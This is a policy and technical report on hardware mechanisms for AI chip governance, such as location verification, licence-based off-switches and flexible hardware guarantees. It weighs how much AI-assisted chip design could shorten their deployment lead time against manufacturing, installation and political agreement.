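# AI-assisted chip design and the lead time of AI governance hardware

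## Governance hardware, chip development and lead time

Governance hardware means features in or around AI chips that let someone check or limit how the chips run. These chips are accelerators, the processors that companies build to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Leading AI developers need them in very large numbers and only a few firms make them, which gives regulators something physical to control, unlike data or algorithms. Most of the features that researchers have proposed are not yet in use on any chip. Some need new silicon, which usually takes years to design, make and install. AI now does part of the work of chip design, so it might also bring these features sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of that time is spent on design rather than on manufacturing and installation.

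### What a governance feature does

A governance feature is a function in or around an AI chip that lets someone verify or limit how people use the chip. Policy writers usually call much the same thing a "hardware-enabled mechanism". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for functions in AI hardware that serve a policy goal. Its definition covers network cards and switches as well as accelerators, and includes functions that new firmware could add to an existing chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites similar features in consumer products, such as the hardware that keeps unauthorised apps off iPhones and the security module that many video games use against cheats.

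Location reporting is the example closest to becoming law. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply after four milliseconds means a round trip of at most 1,200 km and a chip within 600 km of the server. Delays in cables and routers can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think exporters or regulators could set this up in about a year using functions that chips already have, though it would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

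The demand for governance hardware comes from smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, starting within a year of enactment. That deadline would largely rule out waiting for a new chip. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an audit, and legislators were negotiating in November 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence act.

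A second kind of feature is an operating licence. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Other versions expire on a date. Either way, the owner has to get a new licence from whoever issues them, which a smuggler presumably cannot do. The check has to keep working even if an owner with physical access to the chip tries to disable it, so a licence needs much more physical security than its simple logic suggests.

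Counting the computation in a training run is harder still. Rules may use this count as a threshold. For example, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. One Nvidia H100, at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would need about 3,000 years for that, so developers spread such runs over tens of thousands of chips. The H100 already has counters for its own operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a suggestion from the research organisation RAND that chipmakers could adapt them. But calculating the total for a run requires adding up the counts from every chip involved, without counting anything twice, in a form that an outsider can trust. The same paper cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" because they lack working prototypes.

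*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could do all three jobs. It has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor, ideally with a public design, that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It checks the data and instructions going in and out against an agreed set of rules. It can then sign a statement, for example that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model. The secure enclosure is a casing around both chips. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

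Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, hold that a casing that only reveals tampering is enough for verifying a chip's past use, provided that inspectors can examine it. A binding promise about future use needs a casing that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised parties could change the rules after the chips are in place. Engineers could therefore start on the hardware before governments have agreed what it should enforce.

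### From requirement to installed chip

The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides chipmaking into design, wafer fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. IEEE's *Ic Design* splits design into a front end, where engineers decide what the circuit does, and a back end, where they design its physical form. Someone planning a governance feature needs a more detailed list that also includes stages after the chip leaves the factory.

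| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers fix what the chip must do and its limits on speed, power, area and connections. For a governance feature they also need to know what a regulator wants to verify. | Chip designer, with customers and regulators |
| Architecture | Architects divide the functions among large blocks and decide how the blocks connect. | Chip designer |
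| RTL | Engineers write register-transfer-level code, the text that describes what the circuits do, and buy in ready-made blocks. | Chip designer, suppliers of reusable blocks |
| Functional verification | Engineers use simulation and mathematical proof to look for cases where the RTL departs from the specification. | Chip designer, with tools from an EDA vendor |
| Layout | Software turns the RTL into logic gates, places them and wires them up. Engineers rework the result until every signal arrives on time. | Chip designer or a hired implementation firm, with EDA tools |
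| Tape-out | After final checks against the factory's rules, the designer sends off the finished design file. | Chip designer, foundry |
| Manufacture | The factory builds the circuit on silicon wafers, layer by layer. | Foundry, such as TSMC |
| Packaging | Workers and machines cut the wafers into single chips, mount and connect them, and test them for defects. | Foundry or specialist packaging firm |
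| Bring-up | Engineers get the first samples running and hunt for faults in the design. | Chip designer |
| Volume production | The factories make the chip in quantity and screen every unit. | Foundry, packaging firm |
| Installation | Server builders put the chips on boards and in racks, and operators connect the racks in data centres. | Server builder, cloud operator |

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens are among the firms that sell it.

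OpenAI designed its recent Jalapeño accelerator, Broadcom did the silicon implementation, and Celestica contributed the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) names TSMC as the manufacturer. A governance feature inside such a chip needs several of these firms to cooperate and follows the whole chip's development schedule.

Real projects follow the order in the table only loosely. Verification continues during layout, and a signal that arrives late can send engineers back to the RTL or even the architecture. Going back adds design time before tape-out, but after tape-out it requires a respin, a corrected version that has to go through the factory again. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a report on an AI agent that designs chips, notes that a respin requires new masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. An earlier report on the same agent, *Design Conductor* (2026), says that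 a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

The word "test" also covers several activities. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes bring-up, which checks whether the design works, from production screening, which checks each manufactured unit for defects. Reliability qualification, which often involves long runs under heat and stress, is a third kind of test, and passing one kind does not guarantee passing the others.

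### Lead time and the critical path

Lead time is the time from the decision to build a governance feature until enough working chips have it. Estimates depend on where the count starts and ends. OpenAI counts nine months for the Jalapeño chip, from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about sixteen months for the same chip because they start when OpenAI began hiring the team. Neither figure includes manufacture or installation.

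The end of the lead time, when enough chips have the feature, is harder to define because it depends on the rule. An export rule might need the feature only on chips exported from now on, but a limit on large training runs also has to cover accelerators already in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that evaders could combine old, unregistered chips with new, tracked ones to exceed the limit unnoticed. Unless the old chips have suitable firmware, that gap lasts as long as they remain useful. Petrie and Aarne therefore include the displacement of old chips in their estimate of roughly four to eight years for flexHEGs built into accelerators, although they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Because of such lead times, O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on these features cannot wait until a government needs one.

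How much a faster step helps depends on its place in the schedule. Suppose a feature needs two steps, one after the other: two months to write the RTL and eighteen months for everything else. An AI tool makes the RTL step ten times faster. The project now takes 18.2 months instead of 20, so a tenfold gain has brought the date forward by 9%. In general, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

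1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law. However large *s* grows, the factor stays below 1/(1 − *f*), which is about 1.11 here. In Wang's more generous example, writing the design takes up a fifth of the total time and becomes twenty times faster, which gives an overall factor of 1.235. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, not measurements from a real project.

The two steps could instead run in parallel, with one team writing the RTL for a guarantee processor in two months while another develops the secure enclosure in eighteen. The product needs both, so the tenfold gain on the RTL would not make it ready any sooner, because the processor team would already have to wait sixteen months for the enclosure. The enclosure is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, and only shortening a step on that path can bring the date forward. But if the enclosure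 took only 1.8 months, the two-month RTL step would set the date, and speeding up the enclosure further would not bring the date forward.

People who build AI design tools already see the critical path shifting. *CHIA* (2026), which describes a framework for AI agents that do hardware research, reports that first implementations now come quickly and that evaluating and verifying them takes most of the time. *Design Conductor* concludes that an agent has to cover the whole design process up to tape-out. This partly answers the toy example, because a tool that speeds up every design step applies to a much larger *f*. But it would not shorten the steps in the five rows below tape-out in the table.

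### Hours, circuits and dates

Claims about AI in chip design tend to conflate fewer engineer hours, a better circuit and an earlier delivery date. Only the delivery date matters to someone who needs a governance feature by a certain year.

Labour savings are the easiest benefit to advertise. Cadence reports up to ten times the productivity on selected design and verification tasks, but Wang warns that neither this figure nor similar ones from other vendors measure the schedule of a whole chip. A firm can use the hours it saves to run a smaller team or try more variants, and tape-out may come no sooner. The saved hours shorten the schedule when the project would otherwise have waited for those engineers, which happens particularly at small firms.

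A better circuit usually means better power, performance and area (PPA). *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) treats PPA and faster turnaround as separate aims for AI tools. PPA could strongly affect whether anyone accepts a governance feature. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would typically accept 1–2% of extra cost, and perhaps 5% if regulations demanded it, so a compact guarantee processor is more likely to be accepted than a bulky one. Making the processor compact does not by itself shorten its lead time. However, large designs can lose weeks to repeated rounds of routing, simulation and verification, and a tool that finds a good layout sooner may save some of those rounds.

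Sometimes the gains conflict. Suppose an extra month of checking before tape-out removes a one-in-four chance of a respin that would add eight months. The check adds labour, leaves PPA unchanged and delays tape-out by a month, but it also avoids an expected delay of two months, so working chips arrive a month earlier on average.

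## Choosing the governance feature and how to install it

The first decision in a governance programme is where to put the feature, because this determines how much chip design the programme needs. A feature built into the accelerator has to go through every step from architecture to volume production. New firmware for existing accelerators skips almost all of these steps, so a faster chip design tool cannot make it available sooner, though a faster coding tool might.

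### Four routes

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to give an accelerator a governance feature. Those that require less from the factory tend to give less protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

| Route | What it can observe | Resistance to attack | Dependence on the manufacturer | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block built into the accelerator | Potentially everything, including signals that never leave the chip | Strongest | Heavy, and separate for each type of accelerator | Yes |
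| Device retrofitted to existing servers | Data that passes through the device or that it reads from memory | Weaker, because an attacker can try to disconnect it or feed it false data | Moderate, but data-centre operators must cooperate too | None in the accelerator, sometimes a small separate chip |
| New firmware | Potentially most of what happens on the chip | Limited by the security hardware the chip already has | Heavy, because the manufacturer must sign the code | None |
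| New software | Programs and data that the server loads | Weakest against an owner with physical access | Light, apart from security keys already in the hardware | None |

Building the guarantee processor into the same die as the accelerator also prevents anyone from diverting accelerators before the processor is fitted, because the same masks print both. But for every type of accelerator, the designer has to share proprietary details and make room for the block. This approach also doesn't work for chips already in use. Spreading the feature through the whole chip would make it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to inspect, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate block with a public design.

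Firmware runs on small control processors inside the chip. An Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 of them, and some can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. New firmware could therefore access nearly as much as a new hardware block. However, a function called Secure Boot makes the chip reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, so nobody can supply governance code without the manufacturer's help. The same check prevents the chip's owner from replacing that code.

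Software is the easiest route for outsiders. It runs on the server's ordinary processors inside a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the hardware signs evidence of what the machine has loaded. An auditor with the full logs can then check that a developer trained a model with the code and data it declared. The developer can always run other software without these checks, so this route can show what someone did with a chip but cannot prevent anything. Petrie and Aarne think that may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat the checks.

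The routes can also be used in sequence. Code that checks whether a training run obeys a rule needs the same information wherever it runs, so engineers can develop it in software first and move it to a guarantee processor later. If they start early enough, developing the code won't lengthen the hardware programme.

### Retrofits and programmable chips

A retrofit leaves the accelerator unchanged and puts the guarantee processor in a part of the server that operators can already replace. Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects accelerators to the wider cluster, the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Data travelling between servers has to pass through the NIC, so a guarantee processor there could inspect the traffic, encrypt it for approved recipients only, or block it. The processor could also read the accelerator's memory directly.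 Because it treats the accelerator as a black box, engineers could adapt it to a new accelerator without knowing much about that chip's internal design.

Current network cards already have much of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handles up to 800 gigabits per second. Replacing a rack's network cards is also realistic, since Amazon puts its own in Nvidia's 72-accelerator NVL72 racks. Amazon's Nitro cards already serve as a security boundary between customers. But accelerators within one rack exchange data over separate, faster links that bypass the card. Large cloud companies also have their own systems for network management and encryption, which would be expensive to replace with a governance version.

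The server's management controller would be easier to change. It manages functions such as power and security, and in many newer servers it sits on a plug-in module that operators can swap without replacing the motherboard. The accelerator's speed hardly depends on it, so replacing it is less likely to disrupt users' work. However, the main flow of data does not pass through the controller, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A guarantee processor could also go in a spare expansion slot, but it would have much the same weakness there.

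The guarantee processor also needs a secure enclosure, and here too the quicker option has a drawback. An enclosure around a whole tray or rack needs less tailoring to a particular accelerator than one around a single chip, so engineers can probably have it ready sooner. But the more accelerators it contains, the more often one of them will fail, and ideally nobody opens the enclosure for repairs. Operators could install spare accelerators inside and leave failed ones idle. That works better in a rack where all accelerators connect through central switches than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip complicates the routes between the others.

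A retrofit may still need a new chip of its own, but a programme can avoid this by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose circuits engineers configure after they buy it. They still write and verify RTL, but they load the result onto the FPGA instead of sending it to a factory. Fixing a mistake then requires a new configuration rather than a respin. AI design tools could have their largest proportional effect on this schedule, because writing and checking the design make up a larger share of it.

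FPGAs may also be easier to trust. Anyone can examine a published configuration, and the chip's regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot. Engineers can also load different configurations that do the same job, which makes it hard for a saboteur at the factory to know what to target. The main drawback is speed. An FPGA is usually slower than a dedicated chip, and it usually uses more power. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator and, ideally, encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second. They propose using FPGAs or programmable network cards for prototypes and leaving the full security requirements for later.

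Their roadmap for a NIC-based flexHEG also gives a sense of how much of the work is chip design:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt tamper-evident enclosures to data centres | 2–10 |
| Assess existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Design a reusable guarantee processor block | 10–40 |
| Describe workloads precisely and verify the descriptions | about 24 |
| Check automatically whether workloads obey the rules | 14 or more |

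The total comes to at least 52–92 person-years, and the processor block accounts for less than half even if it takes the full 40 person-years. Even if an AI tool designed the block with no human labour, most of the work would remain, much of it in applied mathematics, firmware and physical security. AI might speed up some of that work too, but a claim about chip design tools does not cover it.

### Two versions of an off-switch

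The operating licence stops a chip that has no current authorisation. It is an example of a feature that new silicon can improve. In earlier work, James Petrie proposed a firmware version that relies on the security hardware already in accelerators. This would be the quickest hardware-backed off-switch to deploy, but an attacker who got past that one piece of security hardware would defeat the whole mechanism.

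*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each block has its own usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data, and the chip no longer computes correctly. The chip therefore stops working unless its licence is renewed, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building.

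Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the working circuits around them. An unreliable attack that occasionally gets past a single check is much less useful against thousands of them.

The blocks are small but would still be slow to deliver, because they have to wait for a new generation of accelerators and would require substantial work from leading chip designers. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of scattered blocks could complicate the layout. A flaw in one could also stop a legitimate customer's chip, so engineers would have more to verify. AI tools might help with layout and verification, but they would not remove the wait for the factory or for customers to replace their old chips.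 A government that wants an off-switch soon would probably start with firmware and upgrade to the embedded version later.

### What to settle before the RTL is final

When engineers freeze the RTL, they stop changing what the circuits do and concentrate on layout and final checks, so anything that affects the circuits should be settled by then. Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for a flexHEG, which shows how much there is to settle. Five concern what the system can observe, check and control, four concern security, one concerns updates, and three concern trust that the system contains no back doors. Nine concern the burden on AI developers, such as cost, power, cooling, network speed and false alarms. The last three are readiness by 2027, compatibility with different accelerators, and installation at short notice.

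Some goals determine which circuits are needed. A guarantee processor that just verifies past use only has to observe the accelerator, but one that limits future use also needs a way to stop it. Fuses that disable the accelerator have to be part of its die, whereas capacitors that destroy it with a voltage surge can go on the board later.

Somebody has to decide which data needs encryption before engineers can size the hardware for it, because buyers will tolerate little overhead. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of its computing power or energy. Their estimate is about 3% for the links between neighbouring accelerators and about 11% for all traffic to memory. Dedicated circuits might lower these figures.

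Other decisions can wait because the system is designed to be flexible. If a government lowers a reporting threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>25</sup>, a flexHEG needs only an update with the new number. But if the government first asks for a count of operations and later wants the chip to halt at the limit, a guarantee processor that can only observe will not be able to halt it. Engineers would have to put the processor in the path of the data, redo part of the layout and repeat much of the verification. After tape-out they would also need a respin, and an AI tool could shorten only the redesign.

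Even a flexible system needs an early decision about who may change the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update take effect only if a set number of named parties sign it, for example three out of five, and that the parties can later change the list by the same process. The embedded off-switch is less flexible because Petrie puts the authoriser's public key into the circuit, where nobody can later alter it. Before tape-out, the parties would therefore have to choose the authoriser, or at least agree on who will guard the matching private key.

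### Who has to agree

The chip designer has to act first on every route except software, and even there its security keys matter. But it may have little reason to hurry. IFP, a US think tank, argues that no company in the industry has the mix of skills, resources and incentives to develop hardware verification in time for the coming data centres. IFP proposes a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to build an open, working prototype and hand it to industry. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers would take part from the beginning, since a prototype that doesn't fit their systems would need redesigning later. The programme would end before production, so a finished chip would take longer than three years.

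An agreement between rival states also requires a design that all sides trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three ways to reach one. The states could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or have each bloc supply overlapping parts. Reviewing an existing design looks fastest, but designers usually build commercial security features to resist weaker attackers than a hostile government. A suspicious state may also fear a weakness too subtle for any review to find. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

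If each bloc supplies its own parts, the device might have two guarantee processors and lock itself whenever their outputs disagree. It might also have two secure enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could raise the overhead from, for example, 5% to 10%. They also think the states could mix approaches, using an existing design for the processor, whose logic experts can check after the fact, and a joint design for the enclosure, which is much harder to check. An engineer cannot draw up the architecture without knowing which approach the states have chosen, because the choice affects how many processors the device needs.

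AI tools can draft a specification, find conflicting requirements, and work out several alternatives with their costs in the time a team now needs for one. That could save weeks or months of engineering work. Reaching agreement is harder to speed up. In a joint design, much of the trust comes from each side having to justify its choices to experts who distrust it, and a polished specification from one side's AI does not replace that. Governments also have to decide what they want to limit, and companies have to consent to changes in their products. A programme can start with the parts common to every likely outcome, but building anything else early is a risk.

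### US rules for exported chips

Proposals in the US Congress show how a requirement can be met with almost no new silicon. In May 2025 a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. According to Reuters (2025), the bill would require chipmakers, before exporting a chip, to include technology that verifies its location. A version the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) considered that August still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification".

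*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence act in June 2026, sets a broader requirement (Huizenga, 2026). The mechanism must detect diversion but need not report a location. Regular statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips could be enough. The mechanism must also use techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and the amendment may not be read as an instruction to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A company that had started designing a special location circuit in 2025 would now be working on something the proposal does not require.

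The timetable fits this approach. The Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. It would then assess possible improvements, starting within two years of enactment, and could require them up to two years after an assessment. That second stage might leave time to design new chips, although the department would not have to require any improvements.

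CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. Huizenga's wording is narrower and only bars reading the section as an instruction to require them. The practical result for a designer is similar, since nothing in the proposal creates a demand for kill switches.

Whether location checks are feasible is still disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions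 a demonstration on H100s. This is better evidence that the basic method works on existing chips, but it does not settle how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of them.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the product could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence suggests that part of the necessary software exists, though a tool that customers choose to use is still some way from one that can check on customers who don't cooperate.

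By early December 2026 the proposals were close to a vote. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence act. The Chip Security Act is presumably one of them, since Newsroom America had listed it among three chip-security bills under consideration in November. Beijing had denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the United States can set conditions on its own exports without China's consent, so this kind of requirement is much quicker to settle than a treaty.

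Foster intends to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip can connect. In 2025 he described a similar aim to Reuters, which was to keep chips from starting up without a proper licence. Firmware could probably provide a first version of the licence check on existing accelerators. If Congress also wanted the check to withstand a well-equipped smuggler or a foreign government, designers would have to consider new silicon, and they would need the requirement before they freeze the RTL.

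## Exploring architectures and writing the circuit code

Once the requirements are set, engineers choose an architecture and write the RTL, the code that describes the circuit. AI agents can now do much of this work for small designs in hours or days, and companies have begun to use them on commercial chips. However, many published results measure only the quality of the circuit. Results that also report how long the work took rarely show that a whole chip reached the factory sooner.

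### Searching for an architecture

Design-space exploration means comparing many possible versions of a chip before engineers commit to one. Suppose an architect planning a guarantee processor can choose one, two or four processor cores, five sizes of memory, three widths for the bus that carries data between blocks, and one to eight encryption circuits. That makes 3 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 360 versions. The choices depend on each other, since eight encryption circuits are no better than three on a bus that can feed only three.

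Architects compare versions by simulating them, which is slow because the software has to compute the state of the whole circuit at every tick of the clock. A chip running at 1 GHz goes through a billion ticks per second. A detailed simulator running at 10,000 ticks per second would need about 28 hours to reproduce one second of the chip's work, so simulating that second for all 360 versions would take more than a year on one machine. To save time, architects use simplified simulators and run many machines in parallel. They can also load a version onto an FPGA, which runs much faster than a detailed simulator, but preparing each version can take hours.

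It therefore makes sense to use quick tests to choose which versions to put through slower ones. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improving a small processor ran 115 simulations and prepared 40 versions for an FPGA, but made only four runs on the board. A human set the goals, suggested directions and decided when to stop.

A learned model can reduce the number of simulations further. Engineers might simulate 30 of the 360 versions and train a model to predict how the rest would score. For each version *x*, the model gives a prediction μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). One common rule is to simulate next the version with the highest value of

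μ(*x*) + *k*σ(*x*),

where a larger *k* favours versions whose scores are still uncertain. With *k* = 1, a version with a predicted score of 95 ± 10 comes before one with 100 ± 2, because it could turn out much better. The engineers add the new result to the training data and repeat the process until further simulations stop paying off.

This method can only pick from options the architect has listed, whereas a large language model (LLM) can also write new ones. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ArchAgent, a system that designs cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% on traces of Google's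 workloads, measured by the gain in instructions per clock cycle. On an older set of benchmarks that researchers had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to beat the previous best by 0.9%.

Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, says the work still needed "a lot of human guidance", with people supplying ideas and the LLM working out the details. The result is good evidence that an LLM can invent useful processor logic. But the two days and the 18 days are search times, so they don't show how long a human team would have needed, or whether a processor with the new policy would be ready any sooner.

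A governance programme would rarely need to spend 18 days on another 0.9%. A guarantee processor only has to meet its requirements and stay within the overhead buyers will tolerate, so the architect can stop at the first version that does both.

### How an agent writes RTL

*Design Conductor*, by the start-up Verkor, describes the process in unusual detail. Verkor's agent built VerCore, a small processor core that follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can run. The user supplied a 219-word specification that asked for a five-stage pipeline (which works on up to five instructions at once), an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a software simulator that shows what a correct RISC-V processor would do.

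The agent first expanded the specification into a design proposal that described each stage of the pipeline. It reviewed the proposal by following sample instructions through the pipeline one clock cycle at a time, then wrote the RTL one module at a time in a language called Verilog. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it doesn't check whether the circuit behaves correctly. The agent therefore wrote a test for each module and corrected the module until it passed.

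Next, the agent put the modules together and ran the same programs on the new core and on Spike. In one run, the third value that the core stored was wrong. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table, wrote a short Python script to search it, and traced the fault to a jump instruction. The core had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have cancelled it, but ran it anyway. The agent changed the code to fix this and ran the test again.

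A core that gives the right answers may still be too slow. Synthesis software turns the RTL into logic gates and reports their area and the delay along each path. At 1.6 GHz the clock ticks every 0.625 nanoseconds, so a signal that needs 0.7 nanoseconds to pass through its gates arrives too late. An engineer or agent can split the path into two steps, move some of the work to another stage, or find a faster arrangement of gates. They then have to rerun the earlier tests, because the change can easily introduce an error.

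Verkor's agent took several versions to a finished layout and used the timing results to revise them. It also designed a faster multiplier and a way to pass results to later instructions sooner, neither of which was in the specification. Its best version ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target. The process took 12 hours.

The agent also made mistakes that a human chip designer probably wouldn't. It sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary software, which runs line by line, although the parts of a circuit all operate at the same time. Once it concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a faster circuit. Such errors showed up in the timing reports, but correcting them took time and computation.

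Omissions in the specification were harder to recover from. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, told Tom's Hardware that if people ask for the "best" chip without defining "best" exactly, a model will produce something, and they will then have to correct one problem after another. A governance programme needs to define its requirements especially carefully, because words like "secure" and "verifiable" don't give an agent anything to measure.

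### What the 2026 results measured

Verkor's 12 hours is calendar time, measured from a written specification to a layout. But the core is only about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt* points out that the layout uses a research model of a 7-nanometre process rather than a real factory's rules, and that nobody has made the chip. Verkor expects teams with such agents to be able to tape out the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. The 12-hour run is weak evidence for that forecast, which is about much larger chips.

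Comparisons with human labour can exaggerate the gain. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), an earlier method generated a RISC-V processor in under five hours, compared with about 5,000 person-hours for a human design. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. Dividing the two figures gives a factor of 1,000, but ten engineers could work 5,000 hours in about three months. If the computer ran without a break, the factor for calendar time would be about 400, and this covers only the design of a simple processor.

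*Design Conductor 2.0* describes a larger task, in which Verkor's next agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for a method of compressing an LLM's working memory. The agent started from the published mathematics, a software version and about a page of instructions, and chose the architecture itself. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and fits on a large FPGA at 125 MHz, although the agent tested the complete system only in simulation. Verkor found that human review had become the main bottleneck. Its engineers' only remedy was to think through the main design constraints before the agent started.

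Another test, *HWE Bench*, compares the quality of processor cores but not how long they took to design. It runs cores written by LLMs on the same FPGA as VexRiscv, a well-known open core by human engineers. The best LLM design, from GPT-5.5, scored 525 against 370 for VexRiscv, so even a model that is no longer current beat a respectable human design by 42%.

OpenAI ran a much larger test in November 2026 with two small RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In some runs a model had to improve the existing RTL, and in others it received only a written specification and a template for the connections. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains the scoring of the 9,881 runs. A design got zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it completed per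 cycle on hidden programs and on its estimated clock rate.

GPT-6.2 Astra had high average scores on both cores, and models generally did better when they started from the specification. This seems to favour a separate guarantee processor over changes scattered through an existing accelerator, since the agent has more freedom to choose the structure of a new block. But the test made new designs easier in some ways. The specification could leave out the original core's performance counters and some of its instructions, and the area limit was loose. The clock estimate was also made before the wires were in place, and long wires can slow a circuit considerably.

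The start-up Architect Labs claims to have gone furthest with a complete accelerator. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI system then designed and verified the chip and its firmware in under two weeks. A version called Redwood Nano runs models such as Qwen on an FPGA at 250 MHz, so the design works to a useful degree. The company reports that it found no bugs when it first moved the RTL from simulation to the FPGA.

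The two weeks would be a large saving in calendar time, but the evidence is a press release that doesn't include how long the architects spent on the specification. Architect Labs also claims 1.75 times the throughput of an Nvidia Jetson at a little over half the power. Redwood has not been made yet, so this claim compares a measured Jetson with a projection of how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it.

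Architect Labs also claims that after a change to the specification, its system can usually regenerate, recheck and redeploy the hardware in under 48 hours, excluding tests of the whole chip, whose length depends on the EDA tools. This claim could matter more to a governance programme, because if it also held for a guarantee processor, a regulator's changes to the requirements before tape-out would cause much less delay.

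Cognichip, another start-up, also promises faster and cheaper chip development. A planner should not estimate the savings in time or money until Cognichip or a customer publishes a comparison between finished projects.

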